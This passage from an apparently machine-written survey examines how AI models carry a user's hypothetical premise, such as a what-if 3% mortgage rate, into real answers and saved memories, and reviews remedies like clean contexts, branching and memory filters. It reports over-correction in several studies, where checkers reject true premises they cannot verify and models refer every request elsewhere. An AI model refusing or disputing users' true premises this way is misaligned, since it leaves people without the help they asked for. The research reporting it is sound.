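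### Rewarding a model for waiting

Training can also teach a model to wait to answer until it has enough information. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with RLAAR, a method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and learns from the rewards they earn. In training, a simulated user revealed mathematics and programming problems a piece at a time. An earlier study had found that models in such conversations commit to assumptions too soon.

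In 90% of training conversations, the user eventually revealed every piece of the problem, and the model earned 1 point for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, the user stopped early, and the model earned the point only if it abstained. Training began with whole problems, then moved to problems split into two pieces, and gradually increased to five. The model advanced to the next stage when its average reward reached 80% of its reward on whole problems.

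The researchers measured how much of its ability a model kept when a task arrived in pieces. They divided its accuracy on those tasks by its accuracy when it received all the pieces at once. For Qwen3-8B, this ratio rose from 62.6% to 75.1% on average across four kinds of task. On unsolvable problems, the model recognised that it couldn't answer yet 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Accuracy on mathematics in pieces rose from 72.8% to 82.2%, but accuracy on function-calling tasks rose only from 48.5% to 52.3%.

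Too much training on abstaining severely degraded the model. The next table shows the results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as the share of unsolvable conversations in training increased.

| Unsolvable share of training | Ability kept when tasks arrive in pieces | Abstains when it should |
|---|---|---|
| No RLAAR training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
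| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model had the best abstention score and was nearly useless at solving problems.

RLAAR rewards the model for abstaining, but the user supplies the next piece of information whether or not the model asks for it, so the model gets no practice at finding the question that would settle the matter. The model also might not abstain in the mortgage case, because no information is missing and the conversation instead contains one rate too many.

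### No tests of questions about frames

No published experiment appears to test whether a model asks, when it should, if a question is about the real case or the hypothetical one. All the studies above concern missing details or unclear references. Luo and colleagues sort ambiguous requests into 12 types, including words with two meanings, unspecified places and vague goals, but none of the types separates a supposition from a fact. RegretBench keeps only examples whose ambiguity is visible in the question itself. "What should I budget for next year?" would probably be excluded, because it becomes ambiguous only after a conversation about a 3% loan.

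This could make frame questions harder for models. A request for "a flight to London" is obviously missing a date. In the 3% example, by contrast, a model can produce a complete and plausible budget with either rate, so nothing prompts it to stop and ask. But there are only two possible rates, and both appear in the conversation, so the question is easy to write once the model notices it needs to ask.

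A tester could find out by adapting M R and colleagues' method. The tester would write conversations in which the simulated user privately knows whether the frame is closed, give the model a question that fits either case, and score both the final answer and the number of questions the model asks. The set should include many conversations in which the answer is obvious, so that a model loses points for asking every time.

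### Checking whether a premise is true

An assistant can ask the user which premise they mean. A developer could also have the software check whether each premise is true. In principle, this check would catch a treaty invented for a story that later appeared in a history question.

Models miss many false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for a report supporting the claim. Models that reasoned before answering still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and were only 2% to 11% more accurate overall than the same models without reasoning. In Qwen 3 8B, reasoning raised accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered it on true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both.

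Adding a separate check can do much more damage. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied presuppositions, the things that a question takes for granted. "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" presupposes that she did. The usual remedy has three steps:

1. A model lists the question's presuppositions.
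2. A model checks each one, with or without documents to consult.
3. A model writes the answer, correcting any presupposition that failed the check.

Wang and colleagues compared this pipeline with simpler and more aggressive methods on four sets of questions. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models they tested, graded each reply from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a clear, well-explained correction if the premise was false, or a normal answer with no needless doubt if it was true. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash on questions about cancer, without documents, so the model was grading its own replies.

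| Method | False premise: clear correction | True premise: normal answer | Weighted score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| List, check, then answer | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| Prompt tuned on false premises only | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

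The weighted score reflects how common each kind of question is. The researchers read 100 questions that people had really asked a chatbot and judged that about 13% contained a false presupposition, which gives

score = 0.13 × (average for false premises) + 0.87 × (average for true premises).

They conclude that answering directly is best overall. But in this table, the prompt tuned on both kinds of question does just as well and corrects far more false premises. That suggests the harm comes from optimizing for only one kind of question, as with the abstention rewards.

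On these scores, the pipeline beats direct answers only if about half of all questions contain a false premise. A sample of 100 is small, but the true share would have to be very different from the sample's for that to hold. The calculation treats every point as equally important, though, and an uncorrected myth about cancer treatment could do more harm than a needless objection.

To find the faulty step, Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correctly identified presuppositions, both true and false. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false ones about cancer but accepted only 33% of the true ones. Web search didn't raise that acceptance rate (31%), and reasoning lowered it to 22%. On simpler questions generated from a database, the model accepted 74% of true presuppositions, or 76% with web search. The researchers attribute this to checkers rejecting what they cannot verify.

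This is the clearest evidence of over-correction among these remedies. The users' premises were true, so there was no good reason to dispute them. The study also scored the benefit and the harm on the same scale and traced the harm to a particular step.

Suppositions would probably fare worse, although the study didn't include any. When a user who pays 6% asks about a 3% loan, the premise is deliberately false, so even a perfect fact-checker would reject it and spoil the calculation. A checker that rejects whatever it can't verify might also reject the user's real rate, because no website can confirm it. Before a sincere answer, software should instead check where a premise came from and whether the user stated it as a fact or only supposed it.

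### Correcting a premise and still helping

An assistant can correct a premise and answer the question in the same reply. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for corrections in conversations about 1,080 images. The first three questions describe something in the image correctly, and the next seven repeat the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus. Two of the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged whether each reply corrected the mistake. The benchmark counts replies that don't correct it as "cooperation", so the correction and cooperation rates add up to 100%, and neither measures the quality of the answer.

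Over the seven questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected the mistake about 65% of the time and GPT-5 about 8%. On average, models corrected 56% of mistakes about what something was, 41% about its appearance and 15% about its location. Ten models corrected at least five percentage points less often on the last question than on the first one that contained the mistake, which suggests that repeating a premise can make a model less likely to correct it.

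Some of the best replies corrected the premise and also answered the question. When asked which way a "sedan" was facing, Qwen3.6-Plus corrected "sedan" to "pickup truck" and then gave the direction. The equivalent for a mortgage would be "Your actual rate is 6%, so budget $1,798.65." Ma and colleagues count such replies as corrections but give no extra credit for the answer.

Models needlessly corrected the three opening questions, which were correctly worded, only about 1% of the time. That rate is far lower than the fact-checkers', perhaps because the models could see the image and had no separate checking step. But these questions came before any mistake, so they don't show whether a model keeps objecting after the user returns to the right description. The users also never said they were pretending, so frame use remains untested.

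A developer could instead remind the assistant at intervals to stay with what is known. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested these reminders, called "periodic grounding", in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine invented users each had three 12-turn conversations with the assistant, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. Two models scored how far the assistant had endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

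Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the single instruction (difference 0.03 points, interval −0.18 to 0.20). These results give no reason to keep repeating the reminder, although nine users are too few to rule out a small benefit. No real people took part. The researchers hid the instructions from the judges, but the assistant's style still gave some clue to which version produced a conversation. They also did not test whether the reminders made the assistant worse at hypotheticals, and a reminder to return to the facts could easily interrupt a hypothetical that the user wants to continue.

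## Answering again from a clean context

Labels and clarifying questions leave the 3% exchange in the model's input. A user or developer can instead ask the real question again in a clean context, which is an input without the earlier conversation, or at least without the misleading part of it. The model then can't use the 3% rate, because it isn't in the input. In a small test by Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly far more often once the misleading conversation was removed. But the conversation also contains the size of the loan, and the model can't work out a budget without it.

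### How much to remove

The options below run roughly from removing the most to removing the least.

| Option | What the model still receives | Main risk in the mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | The new question only | No loan size, term or rate |
| One restated message | The question and whatever facts someone copies into it | A careless copy includes the 3% |
| Branch from before the premise | Everything up to the 3% question | No facts from later messages, and no loan if the user mentioned it in the same message as the 3% |
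| User's turns without the model's replies | Every user message, with a placeholder for each reply | "What would it be at 3%?" is still there |
| Selective removal | Everything except the exchange at fault | Another reply may still mention the $533.84 "saved" |

A new chat can also receive the 3% again through saved memory, unless the user opens a temporary chat that excludes it.

### A procedure for answering again

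The restated message suits most sincere questions, because they usually need only a few facts. A person or a program can prepare it and check the result in five steps:

1. Rewrite the latest question so that someone who hadn't seen the conversation would understand it.
2. List the true facts that the question needs, with the user's own words next to each one.
3. Send the question and the facts to the model without the conversation.
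4. Compare the result with the answer that the model gives when it can see the conversation.
5. If the two differ, find what accounts for the difference, and check whether the user stated it as a fact or only supposed it.

For the budget, the rewritten question could be "How much should I budget each month next year for my mortgage payment?" The facts to include are "a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage" and "fixed at 6%". The answer from this clean context is $1,798.65, but with the conversation in view, the model answers $1,264.81. Changing the rate from 6% to 3% accounts for the whole difference. The user mentioned 3% only when asking "What would it be at 3%?", so the assistant should give $1,798.65.

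The clean answer can be wrong if the list of facts is incomplete. Suppose the user had also written "The refinancing went through at 3%" after the messages about the boiler, and the list left this out. The two answers would be the same as before, but step 5 would now turn up a statement of fact, and the answer from the conversation would be correct. If the user's words don't show which answer is correct, the assistant can ask or give both figures.

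A bare reset skips the second step, so the model receives "What should I budget each month next year for the mortgage?" without the size of the loan. It can respond with a question about the loan or with an estimate based on a typical one. The estimate would avoid carryover but still be useless to the user.

A careless rewrite is harder to notice. If the new message reads "What should I budget for a $300,000, 30-year mortgage at 3%?", the model answers $1,264.81 from a context that looks clean. This matches the answer from the conversation, so comparing the two reveals no error. Agreement is weak evidence when whoever wrote the message had read the same misleading conversation. The second step guards against this, because the user never said that the rate is 3%, and statements in the assistant's replies don't count.

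It's also better not to write "ignore the earlier 3% example" in the new message, because Intent-Eval showed that a rejected proposal can lower accuracy even within a single message.

The procedure takes three model calls instead of the usual one. A developer could skip the comparison and always use the clean answer, but would miss any fact the list left out. A developer could also avoid the extra calls by training a model to match its own clean-context answers.

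### Restating the facts with and without the history

No one appears to have tested the full procedure on a closed supposition, but there is good evidence on restating. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split instructions from existing tests into "shards", each with one piece of information. A simulated user reveals at most one shard per turn, and the model may attempt an answer at any point. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

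The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the models received the whole instruction at once, even though each conversation got credit for its best attempt. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then build on those guesses. On code and mathematics, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

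Laban and colleagues then tried restating the shards on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One shard per turn, then all of them restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One shard per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |

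Restating all the shards at the end recovered about half of the loss (52% for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o-mini). Repeating them at every turn recovered 18% and 31%. Putting the same shards in one message with no conversation before it recovered over 93% for both models. The restatement at the end also put every shard in one message and included a statement that the models' earlier answers were wrong, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the loss that remained. This is a strong argument for removing old text instead of adding a correct statement after it.

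The users in these conversations never suppose or withdraw anything. The model's own guesses mislead it, so the results mainly apply to leakage through the model's earlier replies. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models with users who also changed their minds. A user might give a false value and later replace it with the true one, or finish one task and move on to a related one. After two new details, two replaced values and two changes of task, GPT 5.5's accuracy on mathematics fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Two replaced values by themselves lowered it only to 97.0%, while two changes of task lowered it to 87.5%.

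That is reassuring for cases where the user clearly replaces a number. The mortgage case is less safe, because a user who moves from a what-if payment to a real budget changes the task as well as the rate.

Tack and colleagues also restated the user's full current request at every turn while keeping the conversation history. On database queries in which the task changed, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message. The test had only 100 queries, so the remaining 5-point gap could be due to chance.

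When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the assistant to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and take the result to a new chat. After a hypothetical, "everything" is too broad, because it includes the 3% the user mentioned as a what-if. A better request would be "List what I've told you about my actual loan, and leave out the what-if."

### Letting a model write the restatement

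*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. A model called the mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice, which the answering model works from. Another model writes the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. It learned from five examples of each kind of task, which the researchers left out of the test.

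| Model | Full instruction | One piece at a time | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

These are averages over four tasks. The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, but the four scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered about three-fifths of the loss in each model.

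Other ways of condensing the conversation raised scores much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary raised the average to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that recalling facts is not the same as working out what the user wants done with them. The comparison favors the mediator, because its rules came from the same simulated user that the test used, and real users vary more.

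Under one of the sample rules, the mediator takes values only from the user and ignores "AI responses and speculative examples". For the mortgage, ignoring the assistant's replies would keep out the $1,264.81 but not the 3%, which came from the user. To exclude the 3%, the mediator would have to recognize it as a speculative example. The same rule would then also remove the 3% from a follow-up that needs it, such as "And the total interest in that case?"

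### Dropping the assistant's replies

A simpler method keeps the user's messages and replaces each earlier reply with a placeholder, so nothing needs rewriting. Huang and colleagues tried this on real conversations with four models, and had GPT-5 compare the new answers with answers written with the full history. The new answers were modestly worse but stayed on topic about as well. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text. On the sharded mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues' study, dropping the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

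These results are less surprising given that more than a third of the user turns could stand alone. Many others had enough detail for a model to start again from the user's messages alone. Removing the assistant's replies does harm when the user refers to something in one of them. In one conversation, the user responded to the assistant's list of references with "The second one is not working." A mortgage user who asks for "those two payments in a table" would have the same problem.

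Huang and colleagues also had a second model check 729 GPT-5.2 responses for the effects of errors or habits from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%). The researchers took the 96 flagged responses in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated the responses again. The second model flagged none of the new responses. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the problems, not their length, although some of the 96 might also have avoided them if regenerated with the original history.

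In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took completed conversations from the sharded tasks, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Of 1,924 conversations with a clear right or wrong result, 595 had originally failed. The change corrected 303 of those (50.9%), but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded (14.7%) now failed. Overall accuracy rose from 69.1% to 74.7%.

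Results varied widely by task and model. Across the five models, scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that call software functions and fell by 13.3 points on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all the tasks. Filling the gaps with repeated placeholders to match the original length made almost no difference, so shorter input doesn't explain the gains.

These counts are the best available argument for comparing the original answer with the new one before choosing. A perfect judge would have been right in 84.8% of conversations, about 10 points more than always using the new answer, though a real judge would do worse than a perfect one.

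Dropping the assistant's replies removes only part of a closed supposition from the context. It removes the paragraphs about a lighter monthly burden but leaves the user's question about 3%.

### Branching before the what-if

A user who plans ahead can keep the premise out of the main conversation by saving the conversation, asking the question about 3% in a separate branch, and then going back to the main line. The branch stays intact, so they can return to it later for the total interest.

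Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built a system that does this for programmers. In their example, an engineer has spent 12 turns speeding up a Python data-processing job and then considers rewriting part of it in Rust. Asking about Rust in the same conversation could distort later advice about Python, while a new chat would lack the file sizes, time limits and failed attempts the engineer had already described.

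One study compared branched and unbranched conversations in 30 software scenarios that included tangents. Branching cut the context from 31 messages to 13 and raised overall response quality by 2.5%. The largest gain was 13.2%, in a scenario whose tangent was far from the main topic. These gains are modest, given that the tangents were designed to distract.

The system also lets the user copy messages from a branch into the main conversation. Copying the reply of $1,264.81 without the words "at 3%" would undo the separation. A larger problem is that the user has to open the branch before asking, and someone who casually asks "What would it be at 3%?" is unlikely to do that. Software could offer a branch when it detects a what-if question.

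### Repairing only the faulty turn

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than it did with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement helped. Of all replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse. A reply's distance from the final question barely predicted whether replacing it would help, so deleting the most recent replies is not a reliable shortcut.

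Some of those improvements were probably luck. Each conversation had about six replacements, any of which could succeed by chance. When the researchers reran 60 of the largest effects twice, 17 did not come out the same way each time. The method also requires scoring every new answer against the correct one, so it can be used to diagnose a finished test but not to choose what to delete in a live chat.

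*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method for live use that treats the assistant's understanding as a list of constraints. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates which constraint most likely ruled out what the user wanted.

In an invented example, an assistant has recorded that a user wants a direct flight that leaves before 6 p.m. and costs under $300. The user actually said "not before 6 p.m.", and rejects the flight the assistant proposes. Three other flights remain. Loci assigns each constraint an initial level of trust, here 90%. Each flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for every constraint it meets and 0.1 for every one it breaks, and the belief assigned to the flight is its share of the total weight.

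| Flight | Before 6 p.m.? | Direct? | Under $300? | Weight | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | 0.081 | 47% |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 0.081 | 47% |
| C | No | No | Yes | 0.009 | 5% |

A constraint's score is the total belief in the flights that it rules out:

score of constraint i = Σ belief(x), over every option x that breaks constraint i.

"Before 6 p.m." rules out A and C and scores 53%. "Under $300" scores 47% and "direct" scores 5%. Loci leaves the list unchanged if the highest score is low, checks with the user if it is in between, and deletes the constraint if it is very high. Here it would ask whether the user really wants to leave before 6 p.m.

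Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a version of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and sometimes misread the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right one. Checking the constraints from latest to earliest took 20.2, and starting over took 41.8. Llama itself did much worse when asked to find the mistakes. Under the same rule of checking every suspect with the user, Loci's ranking cut the number of interactions by 41.1%.

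Starting again was much less of a disadvantage in a test with travel and restaurant requests, where it took 3.2 interactions and Loci took 2.6. The assistant in that test could recover each lost detail with one direct question. A mortgage budget is similar because it needs only three facts, and restating them is easier than finding the faulty turn. Selective repair is more useful in a long project with dozens of requirements.

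Loci is designed for conversations in which the user wants the same thing throughout and the assistant has misunderstood it, not for suppositions. A user who asks about 3% and then returns to 6% has wanted two different things, and the assistant may have understood both. Loci also starts only after the user rejects an answer, and a user who trusts the $1,264.81 figure won't reject it.

### Deciding when to use a clean context

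Using a clean context does no harm to hypotheticals if the software does it only for sincere questions. When the user asks for the total interest in the 3% example, the model still has the whole conversation and can answer about $155,000. If the software reset the context first, the model would answer about $347,500, the interest at 6%. Whether the method harms hypotheticals therefore depends on how well the software identifies sincere questions.

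Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier for a related decision. It predicts, from the user's message and the conversation so far, whether GPT-5 would prefer an answer written with the full history. For each turn, the software calculates

S = P(full history gives the better answer) − λ × (length of earlier replies ÷ average length)

and keeps the replies if S reaches a chosen threshold. The weight λ sets how much the software cares about saving tokens. This kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% of the tokens, and it also worked on models whose answers it hadn't trained on. A cheap classifier can therefore often tell when old replies are dispensable. But it mainly saved tokens, and it learned to predict overall quality, not carryover.

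If dropping the replies always corrected 50.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 14.7% of right ones, as in Li and colleagues' counts, it would improve accuracy only where more than about 22% of answers were wrong to begin with. An assistant that gets nine budgets in ten right would lose accuracy by doing it every time.

Huang and colleagues also mention ERGO (2025), a method that rewrites the user's earlier messages as one prompt when it detects that a conversation is deteriorating. Its full name, "entropy-guided resetting", implies that it detects this from the model's uncertainty. This signal may not help with carryover, because a model can repeat $1,264.81 without any uncertainty.

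Asking a model to decide has its own weakness, because the model can lose track of what the user wants when the task changes. When Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.1 state what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after one value was replaced, 89% after the task changed once and 82% after it changed twice. The task often changes when a hypothetical ends, so the model may be least reliable at the point where it has to decide.

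None of these methods was built to tell a sincere question from a hypothetical one, and no published test measures how well they would do it. Software could narrow the problem by generating an answer from a clean context in the background for every question, then running a further check only when that answer differs from the ordinary one. The check would still have to determine whether the user was asking within the hypothetical, because the two answers also differ when the user wants the 3% case.

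The decision can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The invented untreated assistant from the earlier example had 25 points of carryover and 90% frame use. Suppose a classifier sends 90% of sincere questions to a clean context, but also 10% of hypothetical ones by mistake. If clean answers never carry the premise over and always fail on hypothetical questions, carryover drops to 2.5 points and frame use to 81%. Cutting the mistakes on hypothetical questions to 2% would raise frame use to about 88%.

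## Keeping suppositions from being saved as facts

A clean context doesn't help if the assistant has already saved the 3% rate, because the entry comes back in the next chat. The best protection is to stop the assistant from saving the supposition as a fact, so it matters at what point the "what if" is dropped.

### How a what-if becomes a memory entry

*Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes a typical memory system. Every few conversations, a language model extracts "facts", short standalone statements about the user. It adds new facts to a store and updates old ones. After every 50 new facts, it merges entries that are similar in meaning and close in time. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves the entries closest to it in meaning. The system keeps the original conversations only for extracting facts and doesn't search them when it answers.

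*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular assistants usually put the whole list of memories into the system prompt as plain text instead of searching it.

The table follows the mortgage question through these steps. The entries are invented.

| Step | What the system holds | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "Fixed at 6%", then "What would it be at 3%?" | Nothing |
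| Extraction | "The user has a mortgage at 3%" | The "would" |
| Updating or merging | The 3% entry in place of "The user has a mortgage at 6%" | The real rate |
| Retrieval | The 3% entry, because the new question is about the mortgage | The conversation that could correct it |
| Insertion | A line about a 3% mortgage in the system prompt | Any sign that the line began as a question |

Extraction does the most damage because the later steps use only the extracted entry. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) includes a prompt for Mem0 that asks for self-contained memories, full of specific details and taken only from the user's messages. Those messages still include the 3% question, and requiring a self-contained entry may make the extractor more likely to turn a question into a statement.

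No one appears to have measured how often this happens to suppositions, but there is evidence on tentative remarks. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave several memory systems a casual remark that Alice had become an administrator. Mem0 and LangMem, which both extract facts, turned it into a confident statement every time. A simpler store that saved each message word for word never did.

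The change in wording affected later decisions. Kwon had five models rule on requests for system access from Alice, who could only view the system. When the memory listed her as an administrator without hedging, every model wrongly approved 81% of the requests. When it listed her as "probably" one, two Claude models approved none and the other three approved 24% to 40%.

Adding a warning to a confident entry was less reliable. In a related test, labeling the entry as unverified made no difference to two of the five models. An instruction to distrust the entry stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then over-corrected, referring every request to someone else even when the memory was correct. This suggests that a memory system should keep the user's tentative wording from the start.

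Corrections within the same session did help. Both products saved Alice's new status if the session later included the news that she had lost the role, and kept the old one otherwise. Kwon ran only four sessions of each kind, but the result is a reason to write "my actual loan is still at 6%" before leaving the chat, even if the assistant's last answer was right.

### Memory built in the background

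ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved entries during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that builds a memory from past chats, and in June 2026 it described a more capable version. Because dreaming picks up things users mention in passing, a casual what-if now has more chances to enter memory.

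Dreaming also rewrites memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This works for a trip the user has booked. The same step could turn "The user may refinance at 3% in the spring" into a memory of a refinancing that never happened, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does.

OpenAI says it evaluates memory against three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current. For the first, it asks questions that depend on a fact about the user and rewards the model for using that fact correctly. None of the three aims includes telling fiction from fact. The company may test for this without saying so, but a system could improve on all three published aims and still save the 3% as the user's rate. However, a process that reads whole chats might make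 fewer mistakes than one that saves entries message by message, because its input includes both the what-if and the later return to 6%.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied chat histories that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European privacy law and donated. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request. All these entries came from the older feature that saves during a conversation, so they don't show how well dreaming works.

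The researchers conclude that 84% of the entries were grounded in what users had written. They measured this by word overlap with the user's messages and earlier memories, which would not detect a supposition saved as a fact. If a user mentioned a mortgage only as a hypothetical, the entry "The user has a mortgage at 3%" is false but still shares its important words with the user's messages.

Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some ratings were too low because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Other low-rated entries were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after a user asked for bands like Nirvana.

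Two of the published examples involve invented worlds. In one, a user asked for a more interesting job for what was apparently a fictional character. ChatGPT saved the new job, creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, without noting that the person was fictional. In the other, a user designing a system of government had changed the Senate's powers "in this model". The saved entry included the words "in their model", which was enough to show in a later chat that the entry wasn't about a real Senate.

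The study did not count suppositions, so it can't show how often ChatGPT keeps or drops such words.

### Filtering before anything is saved

A filter is easiest to add in the extractor's instructions. *DyadMem* (2026) instructs its extractor not to take jokes, sarcasm or exaggeration literally. The extractor must not save a fact about the boss from "My boss is a vampire", but it may note the user's frustration. A developer could write a similar rule for suppositions, with "What would it be at 3%?" as an example of a message that gives no information about the user's rate.

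*MemFail* (2026) includes a test that a developer could adapt to check such a rule. The test gives a memory system a fact with a condition, such as something a person does only when it rains. It then checks whether the behavior and the condition are both in memory, and whether they are still connected. This distinguishes a system that forgot the fact from one that saved it without its condition. For a supposition, the condition would be "if the rate were 3%".

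Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, sort mistakes in saving into five classes. The mortgage examples are invented.

| Class | What goes wrong | Mortgage example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing memory | The system never saves a relevant fact | No entry for the 6% |
| Abstraction error | It saves the fact with distorted or missing details | "The user has a mortgage", with no rate |
| Update error | It keeps an old fact after a real change | Still 6% after the user refinances |
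| Invented memory | It saves something with no basis in the conversation | "The user owns two homes" |
| Inference stored as a fact | It stretches a related remark into a firm claim | "The user has refinanced at 3%" |

Their example of the last class is a user who mentions stress at work and ends up with a saved entry about an anxiety disorder. A hypothetical saved as a fact also belongs in this class. It is an especially bad inference because someone who asks what the payment would be at 3% is probably paying some other rate.

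The researchers sampled 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems and used GPT-5.2 to help trace the causes. When a system answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, they traced the error to saving in 97.7% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because the procedure checked the memory store first and attributed the error to saving if any entry could plausibly have led to the answer. Still, the result supports checking entries before saving them.

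MemGuard labels each statement as a stable fact, an event or a rule for the assistant to follow, and stores the three kinds separately. A new entry can update only entries of its own kind. If MemGuard saved "The user asked about a 3% rate" as an event, that entry could not overwrite the stable fact that the user's rate is 6%. But MemGuard has no label for suppositions. If the extractor has already recorded the supposition as "The user's rate is 3%", MemGuard would presumably save it as a stable fact.

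On HaluMem, a test for hallucinations in memory systems, MemGuard scored 89.5% for accurate extraction, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system, but the two scores came from different models and judges. With the model used for the earlier systems, MemGuard scored 74.5% on a fifth of the test, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 13 points.

Despite its better entries, MemGuard answered 59.5% of HaluMem's questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for an earlier system called MemOS. Separate stores can scatter related facts. On another test, using them without MemGuard's methods for choosing between stores and linking related entries lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%. Adding those methods raised it to 79.4%. MemGuard also takes about 18 seconds to save ten entries, compared with a fifth of a second for MemOS, though the delay would matter less if the work ran in the background.

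### Claims that must cite a source

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, require every saved claim to point to the words that support it. Their system, MEMIR, divides a conversation into passages that it stores word for word. It then extracts cues, such as names and times, and writes claims. If S is the set of stored passages, each claim x must satisfy

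∅ ≠ support(x) ⊆ S

which means that it must cite at least one passage. Only claims count as facts. A search may find a name or a passage, but MEMIR uses it only through a claim that links to it. The answering model receives each selected claim together with its supporting passages.

In the mortgage example, if MEMIR wrongly saved "The user's rate is 3%", the claim would come with the question "What would it be at 3%?", and a model or a separate check could detect that the question doesn't support the claim.

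On BEAM, the set of long conversations also used to test *Grounded Continuation*, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the next best system averaged 40.7. MEMIR scored 32.3 on resolving contradictions, against 20.6 for the next best, and 37.5 on declining to answer when the evidence was missing, against 25.0. On LoCoMo, another set of long dialogues, it led on most kinds of question but not on those that required combining several facts. None of these tests involved a supposition.

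The citation rule still allows a claim to cite a passage in which nobody asserted it. MEMIR's instructions could produce such claims, because they require the model to record the underlying fact and leave out that someone "said" or "asked" something. This usually removes clutter, but in "The user asked what the payment would be at 3%", the word "asked" helps to show that the rate was hypothetical. The instructions allow necessary qualifiers and require the model to skip messages that contain no fact, so a careful model might still get this right. Developers should add an explicit exception for suppositions.

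### What a record needs to keep its frame

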